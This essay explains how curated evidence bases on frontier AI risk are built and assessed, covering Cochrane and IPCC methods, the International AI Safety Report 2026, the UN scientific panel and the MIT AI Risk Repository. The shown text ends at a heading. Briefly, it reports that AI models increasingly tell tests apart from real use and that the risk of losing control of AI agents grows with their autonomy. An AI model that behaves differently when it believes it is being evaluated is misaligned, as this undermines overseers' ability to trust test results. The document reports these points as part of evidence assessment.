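# Curated evidence bases for assessing frontier AI risks

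## What a curated evidence base is and how one is made

A curated evidence base is a body of findings that people select, check, cite, organise and maintain to inform decisions on a stated subject. It may be a long report fixed at its publication date, a database that staff correct every week, or a list of unanswered questions. Governments and expert bodies build evidence bases about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date) and the harm it could cause.

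People easily confuse an evidence base with a single study, a risk taxonomy or a policy recommendation. Take the worry that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In a single study of the kind researchers call an uplift study, a team might give half its volunteers an AI model and the other half only the internet, then compare how the two groups do on laboratory tasks. The result holds for those volunteers, those tasks and that model. A risk taxonomy is a scheme of categories, in which this worry would go under "malicious use" and then "biological and chemical". It helps people check that they have not forgotten a risk, but a category doesn't show how likely the harm is. A policy recommendation would be something like "developers must test for this before release".

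An evidence base summarizes what studies show without making recommendations. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. They add that it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back. A minister could use both statements to argue for strict rules or for waiting.

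### Where the method comes from

Medicine developed curated evidence bases first. In 1979 the physician Archie Cochrane complained that his profession had never organised a critical, periodically updated summary of all the relevant randomised trials. Iain Chalmers and colleagues did this for pregnancy and childbirth, with a database of trials that became a regularly updated electronic publication in 1989. The Cochrane Collaboration, now a network of 11,000 members, began in 1993 after 77 people from nine countries met in Oxford. *Chapter I* of the network's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) covers this history and describes the network's main product, the systematic review. Reviewers write down in advance their question and which studies will count, then try to collect every study that fits. The network presents this as a remedy for bias, the main problem when reviewers search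 for and select research ad hoc. The World Health Organization has used dozens of Cochrane reviews as the evidence base for its guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria and for its list of essential medicines.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a model from climate science for curating evidence for governments. Its authors assess the published literature in very long reports, but the IPCC does no research of its own. Its member governments decide what the reports will cover and comment on the drafts. Under its published procedures, summaries should be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" (IPCC, 2018).

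The first attempts at a curated evidence base for frontier AI came in 2023. To prepare for a summit on AI safety, UK government officials wrote *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on what the best models could do, how they might improve and what risks they posed. Eight outside experts commented on the paper, which was a briefing rather than a systematic review. The officials cautioned that it was neither government policy nor the reviewers' view, that it concentrated on evidence for risks although some experts thought some of those risks overstated, and that it was "by no means conclusive".

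At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science. Under the chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise the best existing research rather than produce new material, and would identify priorities for further research. They would keep to a narrow scope and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the work, with a panel of country representatives to advise him. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that the way governments set up the IPCC had inspired the idea.

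The analogy is loose. Six months later, the mandate's interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), called the field "not yet settled science" and summarized its state at the time, including disagreements.

### The stages, and how each can fail

The makers first set the scope by deciding which systems and risks to cover and whose decisions the work is meant to serve. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate participants for a scoping meeting, and the full panel then decides on the outline, timetable and budget. Mistakes of scope are hard to spot because readers rarely notice what is missing. Bengio and colleagues confined the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition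 had covered. They say so in a footnote, but a reader who skips it could assume that the omitted risks are of little concern.

The next step is to define the questions. Cochrane's *Chapter 3* (2024) breaks a medical question into a population, an intervention, a comparator and outcomes. These parts carry over to AI fairly well. A question about AI can specify which people are using which model and tools, on what task, and against what baseline. "Is AI dangerous in biology?" specifies none of this, so almost any paper will seem to answer it.

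The next step is to search for evidence. Cochrane tells its reviewers to search as extensively as possible, including in regional and specialist databases, partly to reduce publication bias, which is the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. AI research probably has a similar bias, since a test in which a model did nothing alarming is less newsworthy. A team that searches only in English also leaves a sizeable gap, since about 24% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from China, by a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

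Inclusion rules determine which search results go into the evidence base. Reviewers need to write these rules before reading the studies, because otherwise they can, without any dishonesty, end up with rules that admit the studies they already found convincing. Rules that are too strict can exclude useful evidence. The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work, admits government and industry reports if its authors take extra care to check their quality, and excludes blogs and social media. An AI review that copied the ban on blogs would miss a good deal of evidence, because developers and independent testers often publish results as web posts, sometimes with no later journal version.

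By this point the makers also know what they failed to find. An evidence gap is a topic on which a review found little or no usable research. An open question is a stated question, relevant to risk, that current evidence does not settle. The two overlap, but a question can stay open even after plenty of research. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are remain limited, a gap that a good survey would help to fill. Whether AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders is an open question that ten more studies might well not settle.

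Extraction means recording the studies' claims in a form that others can compare. Qualifications get lost at this step. Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. Someone copying this into a table could easily enter "AI finds 77% of software vulnerabilities", which leaves out the competition, the particular agent and the date. A careful extractor records at least the model, its version, the test conditions and the date of the test.

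The makers then judge how strong each claim is. The IPCC asks its authors to express confidence in a fixed vocabulary, based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Judging these separately keeps authors from mistaking agreement for strong evidence, which is a common error. Five papers may agree and still be thin evidence if they all tested the same model on the same benchmark. The IPCC also requires authors to present differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them, so that real disputes aren't hidden.

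Review of the draft is the slowest part. Experts normally get eight weeks to review the IPCC's first draft, and at least six unless the panel decides otherwise. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to review a revised version. Government delegates go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line before approving it, while the long chapters need only "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion. This gives governments a say in the wording of the part most people will read and makes it harder for them to disown it later. To guard against political editing, the summary must stay consistent with the chapters.

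Reviewers need a fixed body of evidence to check, so the makers set a cut-off date, after which they no longer consider new evidence for that edition. The IPCC sets its dates to keep an assessment as current as is practical while leaving authors time to evaluate what they cite. For the first volume of its Fifth Assessment Report, according to the IPCC's *Cut-Off Dates for literature to be considered for AR5* (2012), researchers had to submit papers by 31 July 2012 and have them accepted by 15 March 2013. The IPCC's protocol for correcting errors covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It bars any change that reflects knowledge from after the cut-off, so an assessment can be badly out of date without officially containing an error.

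Cochrane (2026) warns that reviewers waste the whole effort if they do not report clearly what they did and found when they publish, because nobody can then check or repeat the work. After accepting a report, the IPCC also posts its formal review drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

The last step is to keep the evidence base up to date, and many stop being updated. A full systematic review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, as Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge, and some teams have moved to living reviews, which they update very frequently. Larger bodies need their sponsors' agreement before they can start an update. Governments agreed on the current IPCC work programme in January 2024, and the final synthesis is due by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page. Yet Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that governments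 failed at five sessions in a row to agree when the main volumes should appear, a delay that had no scientific cause. Some governments wanted the volumes approved in 2028, in time for a UN stocktake of climate progress.

### What makes AI evidence unusual

A malaria drug is still the same compound when reviewers assess its trials, but AI developers replace the models being studied every few months. In late 2023, the UK government's discussion paper said that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both assessments were fair at the time. At this pace, the IPCC's two review rounds, which take at least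 fourteen weeks, could use up most of the time that a tested model remains the newest.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the AI models. Developers' own tests prompted the extra safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and AI companies' security analyses supply much of what Bengio and colleagues report about criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Medicine has a similar problem, since drug companies hold unpublished trial reports that Cochrane's reviewers would like to see. But an outside group can usually buy a drug and run its own trial, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only in the ways its developer allows. Bengio and colleagues also note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Company evidence may still be accurate, but a curator often has no way to check it, and excluding it would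 leave little evidence on some of the gravest risks.

The last difficulty, elicitation, has no close parallel in medicine. Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software that testers use to draw out what a model can do, and the same model can pass or fail a test depending on it. The discussion paper gives the example that asking a model to think through its answer "step by step" markedly improved its performance on maths and logic problems. It can also help to give a model a web browser or calculator, a little extra training on specialised data, or a "scaffold", which is software that has the model plan a task and then work through the plan. These changes cost far less than building a model, so people may find abilities after release that the original testers missed.

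A failed test, then, shows only that the model did not manage the task under that elicitation. But good scores on standard tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the mess of real work. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which also weakens a clean result. The curator therefore has to record the elicitation method at the extraction stage, because a score is close to meaningless without it.

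### Four views of how to do the work

Policymakers cannot wait for these difficulties to go away, and whatever they do, they risk acting too early or too late, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The people who supply their evidence disagree about what would help most.

- Supporters of periodic expert assessment want a broad panel to weigh the evidence at intervals and publish a dated judgement, and the governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI act on this view.
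- Supporters of continuously maintained databases want curators to add and correct entries as evidence arrives, as Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that tracks AI models, does.
- Supporters of listing open questions think that a clear public statement of what nobody knows does most to steer new research, and the researchers who draw up research agendas and the funders who pay for the work act on it.
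- Supporters of direct testing want public bodies with technical staff to examine the models themselves instead of relying on what others publish, and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute do so.

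## The case for periodic expert assessment

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. It also cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. Officials in those countries have to rely on company announcements, newspapers and whichever researchers happen to contact them, and these sources often contradict one another.

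Supporters of periodic expert assessment want to give all of these officials the same document. A broad panel reads the research, outsiders criticise the draft, and government nominees can object before publication. Nobody expects this process to produce new findings, but supporters hope it will let officials from Brazil, China and the UK start negotiating from the same report instead of arguing about whose experts to believe. In the press release that launched the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations, 2026).

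Supporters also argue that someone has to weigh the evidence, and that a panel can do this with more authority than one researcher. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, does this in a table of cyber threats. For each type of attack, Bengio and colleagues assess whether it grew between 2024 and 2025, what attackers have used AI for, and how far AI probably explains the trend. Phishing and deepfake fraud rose, and they judge that AI very likely contributed, because the work is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report attackers using it. Theft of data and passwords also rose, but they think AI's part was limited and probably secondary to other causes. A list of incidents would show both increases but not how much AI contributed to each.

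### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition took about a year. Advisers helped Bengio, the chair, to plan it from February to July 2025, the writers drew on evidence published before December, and the report appeared in February. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with a team of about thirty people from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI models. Bengio and colleagues list none of them as an employee of a company that builds frontier models. (The larger figure of "over 100" experts, which they also give, takes in the advisers and the government nominees.)

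Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to three groups. The first is the Expert Advisory Panel, which consists of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The second is a group of senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, known for his warnings that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly. The third represents civil society and industry, and includes 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Firms whose models are under assessment can therefore comment before publication. They may catch errors that nobody else could, but they also have an obvious interest in how the final text presents the risks.

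The writing team jointly had full discretion over the content and took up comments where it saw fit, so no reviewer has a veto. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only". Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

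Unlike the IPCC's line-by-line approval, Bengio's arrangement does not involve diplomats in the wording, which probably saves months. But it also means weaker acceptance by governments, since each has only nominated someone who read the draft.

The United States, the most important country, has apparently not even made a nomination. It is absent from the published list of 32 nominating countries and organisations, which includes China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. US institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, by a count that the United Nations panel cites. Some thirty governments may therefore share an account of the risks that has little influence on the US government.

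The UK is more involved in the work than any other government. Nine of the secretariat's fourteen staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Crown owns the copyright. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers alone decide the content, but a reader who distrusts British AI policy would want to know about these ties.

### The editions so far

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report of May 2024, which came out in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before one in India. The summits give the writers a deadline and a ready audience, but the diplomatic calendar then sets the publication date, regardless of what is happening in AI.

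In 2025, developers made large gains in mathematics, coding and science by letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Little of this could appear in the January edition, so the team published two short Key Updates, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. This was sensible, and the team was in effect admitting that an annual report can't keep readers up to date.

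The second edition has aged in the same way. The United Nations panel cites a study finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour programming tasks in the February edition would have become hour-long ones by the summer. Bengio and colleagues did add some material that may stay useful for longer. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on capability forecasts and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Someone reading the report a year later can at least check which of these scenarios AI has followed.

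The other big change was the narrower scope, which excluded subjects such as privacy and bias. In the foreword, Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capability, where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, can cover the broader concerns. Both reasons are fair, but that was a lot to expect of a panel that had only just been formed. The General Assembly appointed its members that same month, and they first met in March. The new scope is also hard to explain because it still includes jobs and AI companions, which don't seem to belong to the frontier any more than privacy does.

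### What each section contains

The sections on risks all have the same layout. Each opens with a box of key information for people who will read nothing else. The main discussion follows, then updates since the previous edition, evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers. An official who wants to know what changed in a year can read only the updates.

The part on challenges comes closest to policy. Many AI tools that scientists use to design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave are free to download. Bengio and colleagues write that governments must decide whether to restrict these tools or actively support them for beneficial research, but they do not say which they prefer.

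The short summaries can be less accurate than the sections they summarise. According to the executive summary, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the section on cyberattacks, it found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, plus some that nobody had planted. The percentage only makes sense for planted vulnerabilities, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains. A large number of expert reviewers missed the error, which is in the part that ministers are most likely to read.

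In the references, an asterisk marks any work that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company. This shows readers at a glance which evidence comes from the industry, and other evidence bases could easily copy it. In a table of example language models, 11 of the 12 references have an asterisk, which is unsurprising because developers describe their own products. Industry sourcing matters more in a chart that shows AI systems approaching or exceeding expert scores on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, where every source has an asterisk.

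The asterisk only marks where a work came from. A paper with a minority of company authors does not get one, and under the stated definition, a university study that a company paid for does not either. Bengio and colleagues describe the Frontier Model Forum as an AI industry consortium, yet their reference for a study it helped to fund has no asterisk, presumably because the Forum is not itself a for-profit company. A marked source may still be sound, and readers have to judge that with help from whatever the writers say about it in the text.

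### The evidence gaps on biological and chemical weapons

The section on biological and chemical weapons shows how the writers handle missing evidence. Its most striking finding comes from a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This result doesn't establish how likely an attack is, because an attacker would also have to acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand. Some experts argue that these obstacles would still seriously hinder novices. Bengio and colleagues say the primary gap is between demonstrated capability and an estimate of risk.

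Uplift studies are the obvious way to close the gap, but few exist, partly because they are expensive. A fully realistic study would also have volunteers practise making a weapon, which could violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and the published results might help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, and then have to argue that these resemble the dangerous one.

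The results so far are mixed. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, who may not have been representative, and they tested models that developers soon improved on. A more recent study found that AI models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. This is the newest and most worrying evidence, and it comes from a company testing its own product. Its reference has an asterisk because the source is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards). Results from the study that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund were not available when the edition closed.

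Some of the remaining gaps would be easier to close than others. Testers have paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones, and more funding could change that. Developers report their results in varying detail and withhold some as too sensitive to publish, and new research by outsiders would do little to fix this. Most evaluations cover one tool at a time, whereas a real attacker might combine several, so Bengio and colleagues cannot tell whether the tests understate or overstate the risk.

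Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or lets beginners do things they could not do before. A government would want to know this before choosing safeguards, since measures that stop a beginner may do little against a trained chemist.

A minister who saw only the 94% figure could easily mistake it for a measure of danger. The list of gaps is meant to prevent that, but nobody has to act on it, and the section does not specify who should run the missing studies or in what order.

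### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel has stronger political backing than Bengio's report. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, no more than two of any one nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

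Under the resolution, the United Nations panel produces an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and presents the report to governments at a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also issue thematic briefs between reports. The resolution limits the panel's work to the non-military domain, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This limit probably made consensus possible, but it excludes some of the gravest uses of AI from the only assessment that every UN member state helped set up.

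The first Global Dialogue was to meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so the panel had about three months to write its report. It held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online, and published on 1 July. The UN had described the July document as the panel's inaugural annual report, but by the launch it had become a preliminary report, with the first comprehensive one to follow in 2027.

The haste had the benefit of fresh evidence. The panel's chart of benchmark scores runs into the spring of 2026 and shows the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rising from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. A box on cybersecurity reports that models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing that spring. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusual security, for 27 years. A government that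 had only the International AI Safety Report would not have known about these results, because the report's evidence stopped before December.

The text also shows signs of haste. The chart of benchmark scores has two captions, one dating the data to May and the other to April. The panel reports that AI models drove a 1,000% surge in security fixes to the Firefox browser, from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those numbers give an increase of at least 1,300%. The economics chapter states that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, while the executive summary gives the baseline year as 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but outside review is meant to catch them, and the United Nations panel describes this report as laying the foundation for wider consultation with external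 experts.

A more serious problem is that the panel describes its meetings but not how members searched for studies, chose which to include, or settled disagreements. It also has no fixed vocabulary for expressing confidence, as the IPCC does. The panel says only that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The closest it comes to stating its confidence is a list of seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across the economy, and whether the 40 or so kinds of instrument for governing AI have any real effect.

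The panel's comparison of labour-market studies shows why a stated method would help. The panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Danish data. It concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments. That may be true, but the US figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, and the panel mentions no such limit for the Danish one. The results could differ partly because the studies covered different groups of workers. A rule for comparing studies would have required the panel to address this possibility.

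The panel plans to stay current between annual reports by issuing thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arise. The subjects it names include the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. According to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Governments will then have two expert assessments to consult, but they should be careful about treating agreement between them as confirmation, because it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. At least three other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, also appear in the author list of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as does Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat.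 The panel also cites that report at least half a dozen times, including for the statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust, because readers have no means of checking it. They work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden and are not hostile to the idea of a panel; Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. They say they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity.

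Part of their worry is government influence. Member states appointed the panel, a political calendar sets its deadlines, and Tucker and colleagues think it unclear whether states can filter what it publishes. The UN's documents give more assurance of independence than Tucker and colleagues acknowledge. The UN states in its FAQ that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance.

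But outsiders cannot easily verify these assurances. The secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work.

The critics make a stronger case about money and interests. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the critics describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth, but it does not publish the amounts or any conditions. As the critics point out, this is awkward for a body that warns about AI power being concentrated in a few rich countries and firms.

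The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but its FAQ does not mention showing the disclosures to outsiders. Some members come from the private sector, and the report lists each member's country but not their employer. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the European Medicines Agency's stricter model.

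Their charge that the panel smooths over disagreement is only partly right. They quote the report as conceding that "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is milder, that no member is expected to. The panel lays out its disagreements on economics in full. It presents both conservative forecasts, in which AI adds under 1% to productivity over ten years, and a full-automation scenario, in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and it explains which assumptions account for the difference. But in its passage on losing control of AI agents, the panel writes that the risk grows significantly as systems gain autonomy and gives no competing view, although researchers argue about this at least as much as about productivity.

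The panel also warns that developers largely design the tests of their own products. Tucker and colleagues object that it nevertheless rests its claims about capability on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Some of that evidence is less closely tied to developers than they suggest. Several of the benchmark figures come from Epoch AI, and the estimates of how fast task lengths are doubling come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Neither builds frontier models. But the box on cybersecurity draws on Anthropic's announcements about its own Mythos model, which readers can learn only from the reference list. Marking such sources with asterisks, as the International AI Safety Report does, would take almost no effort and would answer part of the objection, but Tucker and colleagues also want to know how much weight the panel gives them.

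The last dispute is about priorities. Tucker and colleagues think the panel focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Judging by the chapters, the criticism looks overstated, since the seven domains include one on human rights and democracy and another on culture, autonomy and child safety. The criticism is fairer on the environment, which gets one bullet point among the findings and one entry in the list of gaps. The environment was also among the subjects that Bengio's team dropped when it narrowed its scope, partly on the grounds that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

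Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel dwells on governance failures and neglects laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act. But the panel writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

Tucker and colleagues end with five recommendations. The panel could adopt three of them without anyone's permission. It could publish its method, including how it handles minority positions; release records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback; and show disagreements with calibrated language about confidence. The other two depend on member states and the UN secretariat. One is full declarations of interests and funding, with a standing committee that can make members step aside. The other is pooled funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. The panel could start on the first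 three before May 2027 by trying them out in a thematic brief.

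## The case for continuously maintained databases

A published report is awkward to correct. A reader who spots the misstated 77% figure in the 2026 International AI Safety Report has to hope for a correction or wait for the next edition. In a database, the claim would be a single entry, and a curator could fix it in an afternoon and log the date without changing any other entry.

Separate entries are also easier to cite. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms that people attribute to AI systems, files every press report about an event under one incident number. That number stays the same, so citations keep working even when the description of the incident changes. According to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the founders deliberately left incidents untitled because descriptions change as people learn more.

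Above all, users can sort the entries for purposes that the curators never considered. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) took 1,901 incidents and checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their filings to the US financial regulator. Neither study could have relied on a panel's report, because the report's writers have already decided which events to mention and how to group them.

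### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that people have written about, whether or not any harm has followed. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland built it because writers were using the same terms for different risks. "Privacy risk", for example, could mean a model leaking its training data or government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collected existing classifications of AI risk and sorted the contents into a common scheme. The database now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

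They began in April 2024 by registering a protocol and searching Scopus, a large index of academic papers, along with seven preprint servers. The search covered English-language documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". They later added documents found through citations and experts, for a total of 17,288 records.

Two reviewers labelled a random sample of these records, and software called ASReview learned from their choices and moved the papers most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The reviewers stopped when several conditions, including 50 irrelevant papers in a row, suggested that little of value remained, which left 9,343 records unscreened. This method nearly missed one of four papers that the team already knew to be essential, which was still several thousand places down the queue. The team attributed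 this to a bug, switched to a different machine-learning model, and found the paper within the first two records. Checking for known papers was sensible, but it could only catch a missing paper that somebody on the team already had in mind.

The team then searched the reference lists of the documents they had accepted, and later papers that cited them. They also sent their provisional list to the authors and other experts and asked what was missing. The keyword search had found 21 of the 43 documents in the first version. Of the other 22, 13 came from citations and 9 from experts.

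To be eligible, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks that cut across sectors and places. The team excluded documents about a single sector, tool or category of risk, so even an excellent taxonomy of biological risks would not qualify. They also excluded documents about how to assess risks. They added two of these exclusions after registering the protocol, which is risky, but they disclosed the change.

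The extractors then copied each risk into a spreadsheet in its author's own words, with the page number. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that users of the public version can trace every risk to its source and a supporting quotation. Keeping the original wording protects the entries from the curators' interpretations. But the same danger can then appear many times under different names, so the number of different dangers is certainly smaller than the 1,725 entries.

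### The two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues started both of their taxonomies from a published scheme. They sorted a sample of risks into it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing.

The Causal Taxonomy is based on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these categories also has an "other" option. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team based it on a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and had to add categories for subjects such as failures of AI safety and competition between developers. The risk of someone using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain would be classed as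 human, intentional and post-deployment in the Causal Taxonomy. In the Domain Taxonomy, it would go under "malicious actors" and then "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

The team could place about 86% of the entries in the Causal Taxonomy and 87% in the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague or weren't risks. One earlier framework, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

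Sorting the repository's risks into one scheme showed that the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. A company that took its checklist from one typical framework would overlook two-thirds of the subdomains. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their team has yet tested whether independent users would sort the same risk into the same category.

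### The refresh record

The maintainers run two review cycles a year, screening documents that people suggest through a public form, through contact with authors, or in expert consultations. They date and log each new version. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history:

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
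| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The additions come to about 1,870 risks, more than the current total of 1,725, so the curators have presumably merged or deleted some entries. The announcement lists only additions, which is a weakness in a log because the ability to make corrections is a major reason to have a database.

Slattery and colleagues do not report repeating their April 2024 search. Teams that maintain living reviews in medicine repeat their searches on a schedule, whereas a new AI framework enters the repository only if someone recommends it. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 recommended documents and included 22 (50%). Between March and December 2025, it received 78 and included 9 (about 12%).

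Slattery and colleagues do not explain why the acceptance rate fell. The number of documents accepted also fell by more than half over a period of similar length, so either the screening became stricter or people sent in fewer eligible documents. The public form may also have become better known and attracted more unsuitable suggestions, which would lower the acceptance rate but not the number accepted.

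A shortage of eligible documents could be good news, because most of the backlog of older frameworks may have been added by 2025. The repository launched during the earlier period, when researchers would have noticed that their older work was missing. Or researchers may have moved on to narrower topics, such as AI agents or biological misuse, which the eligibility rules tend to exclude. That would be more worrying, because the repository would look nearly complete while missing new work. Counting exclusions by reason for each period would help to distinguish these explanations.

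A database that people can update at any time is not necessarily more current than an annual report, and the December 2025 additions also show how far one can lag. Five of the nine documents date from 2023 or 2024, including the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which was by then two years old. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's August 2026 index of the website lists no later version of the repository, so the twice-yearly update cycle has apparently slipped.

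Anyone who cites a number from a living database should also cite the version, because counts change and the database's own pages can be out of date. The page announcing version 4, for example, still described the repository further down as containing 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

The repository depends on continued institutional support, and a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the work. Slattery and colleagues promise that if they can no longer actively maintain the repository, they will state clearly on the website whether it is still being updated or has become a static archive. The promise does not commit anyone to continuing the updates, but it matters because an abandoned database looks much like a current one, and a user might not notice the difference for years. The open licence would also let another team copy the data and continue the work.

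### Incident databases

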